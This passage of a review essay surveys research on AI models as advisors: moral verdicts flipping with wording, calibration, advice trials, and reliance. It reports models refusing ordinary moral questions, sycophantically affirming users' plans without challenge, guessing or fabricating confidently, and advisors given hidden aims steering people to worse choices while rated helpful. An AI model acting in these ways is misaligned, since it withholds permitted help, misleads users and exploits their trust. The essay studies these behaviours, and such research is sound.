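Models do well in this table when they have either plenty of precedent or quick, clear feedback, and badly in the one row that has neither. On this reading, precedent can make up for poor feedback, as in the social tests, and feedback may make up for missing precedent, as in the games.

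Other results on research also suggest that models do better when their judgments can be checked. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses that put AI ahead of a human expert baseline on taste in experiments, which is also the subject of *TasteVal* (2026). Researchers can check a choice of experiment by running it. In their own test, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Textbooks explain how to design a study, and others can point out a design's flaws, but no textbook lists the questions that will prove worth asking. *rTaste* (2026) found something similar to a lesser extent, since agents that read a new paper were less good at judging their own proposed experiments.

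This is what the wrong-test argument predicts, but the support is thinner than the table suggests. All the evidence for the bottom row concerns research, mostly AI research. None of it covers foreign policy, moral philosophy or the long-run future, which are what Dai worries about. The rows also differ in the models tested, the oldest of which are from 2023.

The human opponents also differ, and this may be the biggest weakness. The models faced ordinary people or doctors working outside their speciality in the first four rows, but researchers judging their own field in the last. The stronger opponents in the last row could explain the pattern even if precedent and feedback had no effect. The main evidence against that explanation is that models beat specialists at choosing experiments and designing studies, which are tasks with clearer standards.

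Poor feedback also weakens the test. When nobody finds out who was right, the answer key is only opinion, and a model with better judgment than the experts would score as badly as one with no judgment. Carrying out some of the proposals would address this. *rTaste* cites evidence that judgments of research ideas can change once someone has done the work, and nobody has yet done it for the 50 proposals in TASTE. If the proposals that the ten researchers preferred mostly turned out better, the models' failure would be a real failure of judgment. Otherwise, the researchers' 77 percent would measure how much they think alike.

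## Whether a model's judgment holds when the question is reworded

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the right answer or what experts think, because if the model gives opposite verdicts on the same facts, at least one of them is wrong. They change a dilemma's wording, the order of its options or the way the question frames them, keep the morally relevant facts fixed, and count how often the verdict reverses.

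404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on it. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction, because not leaving means staying.

Suppose a model answers each version many times. It says "yes" to leaving 40 percent of the time and "yes" to staying 20 percent of the time. The share of answers that favour helping is then p₁ = 0.4 under the first wording and p₂ = 0.8 under the second, because a "no" to staying is a vote for helping. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the model's stance from the effect of the wording:

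stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1 = 0.2

wording effect = p₁ − p₂ = −0.4

Both scores range from −1 to 1. This model slightly favours helping, but its bias towards answering "no" is twice as strong. It would therefore seem to favour the meeting if asked only about leaving, and the roommate if asked only about staying.

Some reversals happen because models' answers vary from one run to the next, so a fair test also has to ask the identical question several times. Some rewordings also carry information that a good judge should use, so a changed answer can be reasonable.

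### Contradictory advice in 2022 and 2025

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question several ways and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

They then showed one of six such answers to 1,851 Americans facing a trolley dilemma, and analysed the 767 who correctly identified the advice and its source. These people's judgments moved towards the advice they had read, but 80 percent said they would have judged the same way without it. Because the team chose three answers on each side, the study shows that ChatGPT contradicted itself but not how often.

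Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared how much rewording a question changes the judgments of models and people. They gave 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

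The models' bias towards inaction also made them look more generous when helping others required no action. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. According to 404 Media, the models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

Further experiments with 474 and 491 people found the contradiction in the roommate example. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models leaned towards "no".

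The biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025) that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the version without that training did not, and neither did one tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect such biases. This also limits the blind comparisons, because a rater sees a letter in only one wording and cannot tell whether another wording would have produced the opposite advice.

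A bias toward inaction does not determine every answer, though. GPT-4 told the husband with the trust fund to confess, even though keeping quiet was the inactive choice.

### Retests in 2026

Some reported reversals are refusals. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) reran an experiment from *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) and added new wordings. GPT-4o answered "yes" to "Should I pull the lever?" 14 percent of the time and to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" 99 percent of the time. The questions differ slightly in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. But GPT-4o rarely answered "no" to the first question either, and in 69 percent of its replies to that question it refused or gave no clear answer.

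Himmelreich found that two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, answered "yes" to pulling the lever in the trolley problem 86 to 100 percent of the time under every wording. They were much less consistent on the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing a stranger to his death. When the prompt only named the dilemma, o3-mini endorsed pushing 2 percent of the time and refused 86 percent of the time. When the prompt described the scene, it endorsed pushing 71 percent of the time and never refused. GPT-4o's "yes" rate on one identical prompt fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the system around the model.

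Huang tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 established dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. The experiment split the wording effect into a pull towards the word "yes" or "no", a pull towards whichever answer comes first or last, and a pull towards giving an affirmative verdict, which shows up only when neutral labels such as A and B replace "yes" and "no". Every model showed at least one of these pulls. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total effect of −0.91 out of a possible 1, of which −0.70 was a pull towards "no". GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary test, at −0.08, but had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict.

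The most useful result for advice came when Huang dropped the answer options and let the models state a decision in their own words. They committed to a course in 97.5 percent of replies, and these decisions closely matched how they rated each course on a scale (a median correlation of 0.87). Much of the yes–no bias therefore comes from the answer format, and people seeking advice from a chatbot seldom require a one-word answer. The stories never changed, however, so this isn't evidence that the models' judgment holds when a dilemma is told differently.

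In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, without altering the conflict. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same prompt run three times) | 8.3% |
| Small edit, such as a different location | 7.5% |
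| Added line of self-blame, self-defence or others' opinions | 10.8% |
| Retold in a neutral first person or in the third person | 24.3% |
| Model asked to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

Even trivial edits probably changed a few verdicts, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits have no more effect than chance. Their 8.3 percent figure for chance is the share of posts on which any of three runs differed, while the other rows compare one new verdict with the usual one. A single repeat would differ from the usual verdict one third to two thirds as often, or on roughly 3 to 6 percent of posts.

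Changing the narrator clearly affected the models' judgments. It might have affected a perfect judge's too, because a person's account of their own quarrel deserves more suspicion than a neutral report. The models' judgments are harder to justify in one case, where a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often left her with severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic". His confidence is some evidence about his character, but his actions were the same in both versions.

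The last row of the table is the closest to ordinary use. Models given only the post blamed the poster in 9.2 percent of cases and offered support and practical suggestions instead, while models that had to pick a verdict blamed the poster in 38.2 percent. Another model had to infer the verdicts from the free-text replies, and two human checkers agreed on the exact category only 66 percent of the time, though they agreed 89 percent of the time on whether the poster was at fault. Across all the changes of instructions, 1,715 verdicts moved towards clearing the poster and 395 towards blaming them. The models could evidently find fault when asked to judge but mostly did not do so without being asked, which fits the excess agreement that Cheng and colleagues measured.

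### Why close cases flip

The verdicts that changed most were the ones that blamed nobody (54 percent) or everybody (51 percent). Verdicts that blamed only the other person changed 9 percent of the time. Huang's model of the wording effect explains this pattern. Let θ be the model's underlying stance on a dilemma, m the push that a wording gives, and s how hesitant the model is. The chance of favouring a course under the two wordings is then

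p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

If m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) gives 73 percent under one wording and 27 percent under the other, a gap of 46 points. A model with a firm view (θ = 0.8) gives 99 and 95 percent, a gap of 4 points. The wording has the same strength in both cases, but it changes the favored answer only when the model is undecided.

A test full of easy cases will make a model look consistent. People most want advice on close calls, which are also the cases that Johnson and colleagues' definition of wisdom covers. Earlier work by Lazar's group found that distracting details barely affected which considerations models identified. Models may be consistent about which considerations count but much less consistent about how to weigh them.

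Other tests also found that wording changes models' choices. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), models chose which of two patients should receive treatment, then learned a further fact about race, wealth or caring duties in either neutral or morally charged words. Charged wording made GPT-5-mini switch patients almost every time. Switches were more common when the two patients stood to benefit by similar amounts. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that describing the same odds as gains or as losses changed the advice of all seven models tested, by more than the advice varied between repeated runs. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models chose between their own safety and a group's interest. One option received 4.3 percent of answers when the prompt stressed individual risk and 68.8 percent when a logically equivalent prompt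 stressed cooperation.

Small models are the most sensitive to rewording. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each worded as both "They should" and "They should not". The four smallest models agreed with the first statement 24 percent of the time and rejected the second 77 percent of the time, so they often disagreed with both. Someone who thinks an action is optional could coherently reject both statements, but human coders found only one of 198 replies that explicitly made that judgment. In 13 percent of the coded replies, the model's reasoning contradicted its decision. Large commercial models were mostly steadier. Reasoning also reduced sensitivity to wording, by 57 percent in Grok 4.1.

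### How consistent people are

People are also inconsistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge the same six life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Of the ratings, 49 percent changed, and 14 percent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The models in the Reddit study gave contradictory judgments less often than these people did when they received an identical prompt again, though the dilemmas were different and there was no week-long gap.

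People also respond to framing. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms, and found an average effect of d = 0.50, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. If half of people choose an option under one description, an effect of 0.22 means about 59 percent choose it under the other, and an effect of 0.50 means about 69 percent. The corrected figure is close to that of the least biased of Cheung's four models, though Cheung tested a different kind of rewording.

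The way a question is presented also affects human experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that the framing and order of moral puzzles swayed professional philosophers as much as they swayed other academics, even after a required pause to consider other ways of describing the case. But Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports on a study in which language models' biases were often larger than those of practising doctors.

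The human baseline is low, so a model whose answers change on close calls is not necessarily worse than a columnist. But in direct comparisons, wording effects were several times as large in models as in people, and some of them, such as the pull towards "no", barely exist in people. A model's errors also run in the same direction for everyone who uses it. Asking the same model five times will mostly repeat one leaning, whereas the different leanings of five friends would partly cancel out.

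Passing the test would not be enough to show good judgment either, because a model that always recommended staying in the meeting would pass even when that was bad advice. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### Humility on a questionnaire

Nobody can judge every borderline case consistently, but a wise judge should recognize which ones they are. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that describe themselves as humble judge any better. They gave fictional cases of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD to 35 Polish physicians and psychologists and to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each case, the assessors rated the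 person's functioning from 1 to 5 and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care, a decision that in Poland can entitle a family to substantial support.

The assessors also completed a nine-item questionnaire on intellectual humility, which asks how willing they are to accept that they may be wrong. The models averaged 41.4 out of 45 and the experts 29.0, or about 4.6 and 3.2 per item on a five-point scale.

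This humility made no visible difference to the decisions. In both groups, the ratings of functioning were unrelated to the decisions about care, and humbler assessors were no more coherent. Moving the bad news to the start of the case and replacing a neutral photograph with an unhappy one should not have mattered, and neither change had a significant effect on either group.

The evidence of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds. The analysis seems to compare how many people each assessor approved with that assessor's overall ratings, so it could miss an assessor who was consistent case by case. The sample of 35 experts and seven models may also have been too small to detect a real relationship. Physicians approved support in 3.7 of their ten cases on average and psychologists in 5.4, though they rated functioning similarly, because most psychologists counted communication and relationships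 as basic needs and most physicians did not. The models mostly used the physicians' definition. None of them raised this disagreement about values, although they professed openness.

Describing oneself as humble is weak evidence of humble judgment, since an arrogant person may sincerely agree that they are open to correction. It is even weaker evidence for a chatbot, because developers train chatbots to sound modest, and agreeing with "I accept that my views may be wrong" is the modest answer on a questionnaire. The models' scores also varied much less than the experts', with a standard deviation of 2.0 against 8.1, as one would expect if the models had all learned the same polite reply. Wodziński and colleagues suspect that the scale measures this training rather than caution. Humble judgment would show in behaviour, such as being less confident on the cases a model gets wrong, changing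 its answer when new facts arrive but not when only the wording changes, or asking for missing information.

### Knowing when not to answer

Whether models behave this way bears on Johnson and colleagues' claim that poor monitoring of their own thinking holds models back. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find that researchers have not agreed on how to define this skill or whether models have it. Some of the studies they cover find behaviour that resembles reflection, while others conclude that models are still far from giving useful judgments of their own confidence.

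Confidence can be good in two ways. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy overall, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. Sensitivity means that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that gave 70 percent confidence on every question and got 70 percent of them right would be perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity. People taking advice need to know which answers to distrust, and that model's confidence would not help them tell.

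A simpler measure is how often a model guesses when it does not know. The guessing rate takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and gives the share on which it offered a wrong answer instead of declining:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

Models guess, sometimes with high certainty. Liu and colleagues cite Simhi and colleagues, who found confident fabrication consistently across models and tasks. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found it in reasoning models too, where flawed attempts at reflection reinforced the errors. More reasoning therefore does not guarantee that a model will guess less.

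How often a model misleads people depends on how much it knows as well as how often it guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose one model knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses on 60 percent of the rest, while another knows 50 and guesses on 10 percent of the rest. The first gives 12 wrong answers and the second gives 5, but the second leaves 45 questions unanswered. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and bad advice about a marriage or an illness can do a lot.

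Refusing does not always show that a model knows its limits. o3-mini declined to discuss the footbridge dilemma until the prompt described it, though the description made the dilemma no easier. When a model lacks a fact it needs to give advice, usually only the person asking can supply it. In the Reddit study, the models could decline to give a verdict, as forum members do when they need more information, but under two of the structured prompts they did so in 2 percent of cases or fewer. Most of the posts may have contained enough detail to judge. Still, a model that declines every obscure factual question could advise the husband with the trust fund without asking how the couple had shared their expenses.

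## What happens to people who take the advice

An advisor can be inconsistent on close cases and still help most people who ask, and well-written advice can have no effect. Outcome studies measure whether advice helps, and researchers published several in 2025 and 2026. They mostly found that people readily act on models' advice, but there are few signs that doing so improves their lives.

### Twenty minutes with a chatbot

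The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran the largest trial. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Each person picked health, careers or relationships, answered some questions about their situation, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers varied how much the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the person's answers. A control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies instead.

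Participants filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95 percent completed the last one, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the results.

In August 2026 the team released a larger version with two more models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Japanese sites ITmedia (2026) and Pahoo (2026) report its main figures.

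| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Said they followed the advice, personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3% |
| Said they followed the advice, hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Lasting gain in well-being over the hobby group | None | None |
| People who would have seen a possibly harmful reply without a filter | 0.96% | 1.13% |

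People in both groups felt better straight after talking, but those who had discussed a problem improved less than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, both groups were back where they started. In the 2025 data, the gap between the groups at follow-up was −0.02 on the combined well-being score, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. If the score is standardised, as such scores usually are, the interval excludes even a benefit of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

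Low uptake does not explain the result. Suppose following personal advice adds b to a person's well-being, beyond what the hobby group gained, and advice does nothing for people who ignore it. If 75.6 percent follow it, the group's average rises by 0.756 × b. The top of the interval is 0.04, so b could be at most about 0.05.

People who said they had followed the advice reported a larger improvement than people who had not, but the same was true of those who followed advice about hobbies. The researchers could not assign people to follow advice, and someone who is ready to make changes may both act on a suggestion and feel better for other reasons.

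The trial also showed no sign of general harm. Between 6 and 8 percent of people in each group had noticeably worse scores on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, whether they had discussed problems or hobbies.

The 2026 version shows that the result is not specific to GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro came out about 18 months after GPT-4o and is far better at technical work, but talking to it produced no lasting gain either. This is consistent with a wisdom lag, but also with a measure that no 20-minute conversation can change.

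### Self-report, a single session and the choice of control

Nobody checked whether people had done what they said they did. More than half of the hobby group also reported following the chatbot's advice, and some people probably say yes because they think the researchers expect it. The gap between the groups, which was 16 points in 2025 and 19 to 24 points in 2026, better measures the influence of personal advice. Even that gap includes people who would have done the same thing anyway, such as someone who asked about getting fit but was already planning to start running.

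Like the therapy comparisons, the trial covered only one session, so people could not go back to the chatbot and report how its suggestion had turned out. Some decisions, such as changing careers, also take longer than three weeks to show results.

The control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies, which separates the effect of the advice from any lift in mood that may come from talking to a friendly chatbot about anything. But the hobby chatbot also gave advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so the trial compares two kinds of advice from a model. It had no group that talked to a person and none that had no conversation. A single conversation with a counsellor might also have had no detectable effect after three weeks, in which case the result would not be evidence about how models compare with people.

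General well-being may also be the wrong thing to measure. If the husband with the trust fund had taken part and confessed to his spouse, he might well have felt worse three weeks later even if the advice was right. The trial is good evidence that a short talk with a chatbot about a problem doesn't make people happier for long, but much weaker evidence about whether the advice was sound.

Giving the model the person's details was the only change in instructions that made people more likely to follow its advice (77.7 percent against 73.6). It also left them slightly better off at follow-up than people whose chatbot lacked those details, though no better off than the hobby group. These differences would be expected if practical advice has to fit the person's situation.

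People also did not become much more careful when more was at stake. In the 2026 version, more than 65 percent followed advice that the researchers' software had classed as high-stakes, and about 64 percent followed advice on problems classed as very severe. The advisor has to provide any caution that users don't. In this trial, some of it came from a filter that blocked harmful replies before anyone saw them, which ordinary chatbots may lack.

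### A donation discussed live

Maier and colleagues measured people's choices with real money instead of self-report. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. Some people first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with no one. The researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of advisor they had. The analysis covered 572 people, including those who acted as advisors.

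People rated the model much higher on advice quality (d = 0.89) and also found it more rational (d = 0.98), more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and more convincing (d = 0.91). These margins are as large as GPT-4's lead over the newspaper columnists, and this time the raters were the people who had asked for the advice.

People who talked to the model donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who talked to no one. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that advice had no effect. The £4.60 gap between the model group and the no-advice group has a standard error of about £2.90, so the 95 percent interval runs from a drop of roughly £10, a third of what people gave without advice, to a rise of £1.

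Most people stuck close to what they had first planned. Those with an advisor wrote down a provisional amount before the chat, and the published test statistic implies that this amount accounts for about 69 percent of the variation in final donations. Advisors affirmed people's plans far more often than they challenged them. The rate of affirming was 87 percent for the model and 47 percent for human advisors, while the rate of outright challenges was 0 percent for the model and 3 percent for human advisors. The more an advisor of either kind agreed with someone, the less manipulative that person thought the advisor was.

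Maier and colleagues also asked the model for its decision directly, without a conversation. It gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, even when the instructions cast it as an advisor. In the live chats, it accommodated the people it was advising, so when it named a figure at all, it suggested £36.70 on average. The human advisors suggested a similar amount, £35.90, which is unsurprising because they came from the same pool as the people they advised.

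A good advisor should accommodate people to some extent. A person who mentions an overdue bill has given a good reason to keep more of the money, and the direct question included no such detail. But if giving everything was the better answer without special reasons to keep some, a candid advisor would sometimes have argued for it against someone's plan, and the model never openly opposed a plan. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning advisees to state a high or low first figure while keeping everything else about them the same. A wise advisor's suggestion should barely change with that figure.

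The gap between £97 and £37 also matters for tests that give a model a dilemma and grade its answer. Those tests measure how a model answers alone, but the advisor in this experiment behaved quite differently.

The human advisors were a weak comparison because they were ordinary participants with no training and perhaps little interest. They typed an average of 65 words per conversation, while the model typed 525. Only 64 percent of the people who talked to them believed they were talking to a human, although the researchers had assured them they were. The main results held when the analysis left out the doubters. The experiment shows that people can rate a model far above an ordinary stranger without the model having any more visible influence on what they do, but it does not compare the model with a good advisor.

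### Medical questions from the public

Advice can also fail to get from the model to the person. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of ten medical situations and asked them what the patient might have and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

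Working alone from the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, which was no better than the control group.

In the transcripts, the models usually mentioned at least one relevant condition, but less often than when they were given the whole description, presumably because people left out details and the models did not ask for them. People then often did not include the right suggestion in their final answers. A relevant condition came up in most conversations but in only about a third of the answers.

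A good doctor addresses both of these problems by asking about what the patient has not thought to mention and making sure the patient leaves knowing which possibility matters. Tests that give a model a complete case and grade its reply measure neither skill. The trial therefore suggests that high scores on medical cases overstate how much a model would help someone at home. The result also fits the therapy studies, where models did well in single replies but worse at adapting to a person over a session.

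On their own, the models were right about the illness far more often than they were right about what to do. Deciding what to do is closer to practical judgment, so this is some evidence of a wisdom lag. But the gap may partly reflect the marking, because doctors can reasonably disagree about whether a patient should see someone today or tomorrow.

The trial may understate how much the models can help. Its participants were imagining an illness, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully. The models are also old. Microsoft's diagnostic system asks its own questions, so it might miss less of what a patient could tell it, but it was tested on simulated patients that answered whatever it asked.

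### Money advice and the life-cycle model

Economists have a standard account of how people should spend and save, which gives financial advice something like an answer key. In the life-cycle model, a person chooses spending c in each year t to get as much satisfaction as possible over a whole lifetime:

maximise E[Σ βᵗ u(cₜ)]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, such as losing a job or a fall in share prices. The factor β, slightly below 1, makes later years count a little less. The function u gives the satisfaction from spending. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so people do best by keeping their spending fairly steady. Someone who earns $60,000 a year for 40 years and then nothing for 20 should spend about $40,000 a year throughout, if we ignore interest, tax and risk.

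MIT Sloan describes a study that measured AI advice against a detailed version of this model, with realistic jobs, taxes and investments. The researchers asked 1,000 adults to write their own questions about spending and investing for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They then simulated people who asked such questions repeatedly from age 22 to 89 and followed the AI's advice. Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to what the theory prescribes.

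This is one of the more favourable results for models as advisors. The questions were also more realistic than those in most marked tests, because they came from ordinary people, who leave things out. But no one in the study followed the advice. The medical trial gives reason to doubt that people would take away what the model meant, and few would follow a chatbot's advice for 67 years.

The life-cycle theory that serves as the answer key also takes a person's preferences as given and works out the best plan for them, but much of what makes money decisions hard is not knowing what one wants. The theory doesn't cover spending decisions such as whether to help a brother who has gambled away his savings. The kind of financial advice it does cover is well documented in books and websites, so the result fits the pattern of language models doing well where there is plenty of precedent.

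### Advice with a hidden aim

In the studies described so far, the models were meant to help. Researchers have also given advisors a hidden aim to see whether people notice bad advice when they act on it themselves.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people make decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and about emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be the best. One AI advisor was neutral. Another had secret instructions to promote a worse option, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of established persuasion tactics.

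Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports the results of a study published in PNAS in September 2026. The study's two misaligned advisors raised the odds that people preferred a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. Yet in the financial decisions, 86.8 and 78.9 percent of people called these advisors helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 86.5 and 75.6 percent, compared with 87.2 percent for the neutral one.

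These numbers can go into Bayes' rule in place of the illustrative ones. Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be neutral or misaligned, and a user calls it helpful. In the financial decisions, the chance that it was neutral rises from 50 percent to between

0.975 / (0.975 + 0.868) ≈ 53 percent and 0.975 / (0.975 + 0.789) ≈ 55 percent

It rises to between 50 and 54 percent in the emotional decisions. A user saying the advice helped is therefore almost no evidence that the advisor was acting in their interest. The earlier figure of 53 percent for a win in the ratings was made up, but it was about right for this purpose.

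Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same share index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a bank's chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 percent. Telling people that the bank would profit made no difference.

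AI advice can sway experts too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of statistics to study cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI assistant and recommend whether a policy should continue. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and the assistant argued for one chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the option it argued for 86 percent of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated its arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the assistant.

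Nobody was harmed, because both options were defensible. But it is worrying that a coin flip determined most of the analysis and that more than half of the specialists considered the final recommendation more their own than the assistant's.

This seems to conflict with the donation experiment, where advice changed little. The most likely reason is that people deciding how to split £97 already had a feeling about it before the conversation, and the model mostly agreed with them. The specialists had no strong preference about the technical choices they faced, and the assistant argued for a side. If that is right, models influence people most when they are undecided, which is also when they most need good judgment from an advisor. The two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

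### Growing reliance

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people treat a model as an oracle, meaning they ask it to make a personal judgment for them instead of using it to help them think. For example, someone might ask "Does this text mean that she is upset?" rather than "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?", which would leave the judgment to them.

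Fifty-two Americans shared an analysis of their chat histories, which covered 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Another model sorted the messages. Among questions on personal matters, the share that treated the chatbot as an oracle rose fairly steadily over the period. People did not realise how much they did this. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common way of using a chatbot. Asking it to make a decision was the most common use in their histories but ranked fourth in their own accounts. After they saw the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

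Fifty-two people willing to share their chat histories are not a representative sample of users. The category is also broad. It includes asking a model to draft an email requesting an extension, which most people would not count as giving up their judgment.

Part of the increase may come from how people see AI. In an experiment, Cheng, Lam and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were facing with either an AI or what they believed was another participant. The partner was always one of the same three models. People treated the AI as an oracle in 20.0 percent of their messages and the supposed human in 11.1 percent. The models also wrote differently when playing a human, which could account for some of the gap.

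Relying on a model for advice is only a problem if it displaces something better. If a model advised as well as a thoughtful friend and was available at midnight, asking it more often would be sensible. So it matters most whether asking a model replaces talking to other people. Stanford (2026) reports that almost a third of American teenagers use AI for "serious conversations" instead of reaching out to other people.

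*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot felt better understood by it as the weeks went on. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20), although they spent as much time with others.

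The drop is small. If one person were picked at random from the agreeable group and one from the comparison group, the person from the agreeable group would report lower satisfaction about 56 percent of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues had also classed this measure as exploratory in advance. Still, the result is consistent with the Science experiments, in which a single agreeable conversation made people less willing to repair a quarrel. The agreeable chatbot produced no offsetting gain in intellectual humility. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

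*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) followed 992 people through five days of conversations with a chatbot about relationships. One group's chatbot used earlier sessions, another's used a questionnaire the person had filled in, and the third's had no information about the person. In all three groups, people became more willing to take the chatbot's advice as the days passed. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

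Comfort with human advisors fell in two of the groups but held steady in the group with the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to use it in place of a person. Every group used a chatbot, so the fall might have other causes, such as answering the same questions twice in a week. The study does show that trust in the chatbot grew with use, before people could have learned how most of its advice had turned out.

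### The missing trial

No trial in this literature has compared a model with a competent human advisor and followed people for months. Studies so far have compared model advice with a chat about hobbies, an untrained stranger, people's usual sources at home, an economic theory, or another version of the chatbot, so they can't show whether a person with a hard decision would do better asking a model or a good counsellor.

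Such a trial would be feasible. The number of people needed in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size d, is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

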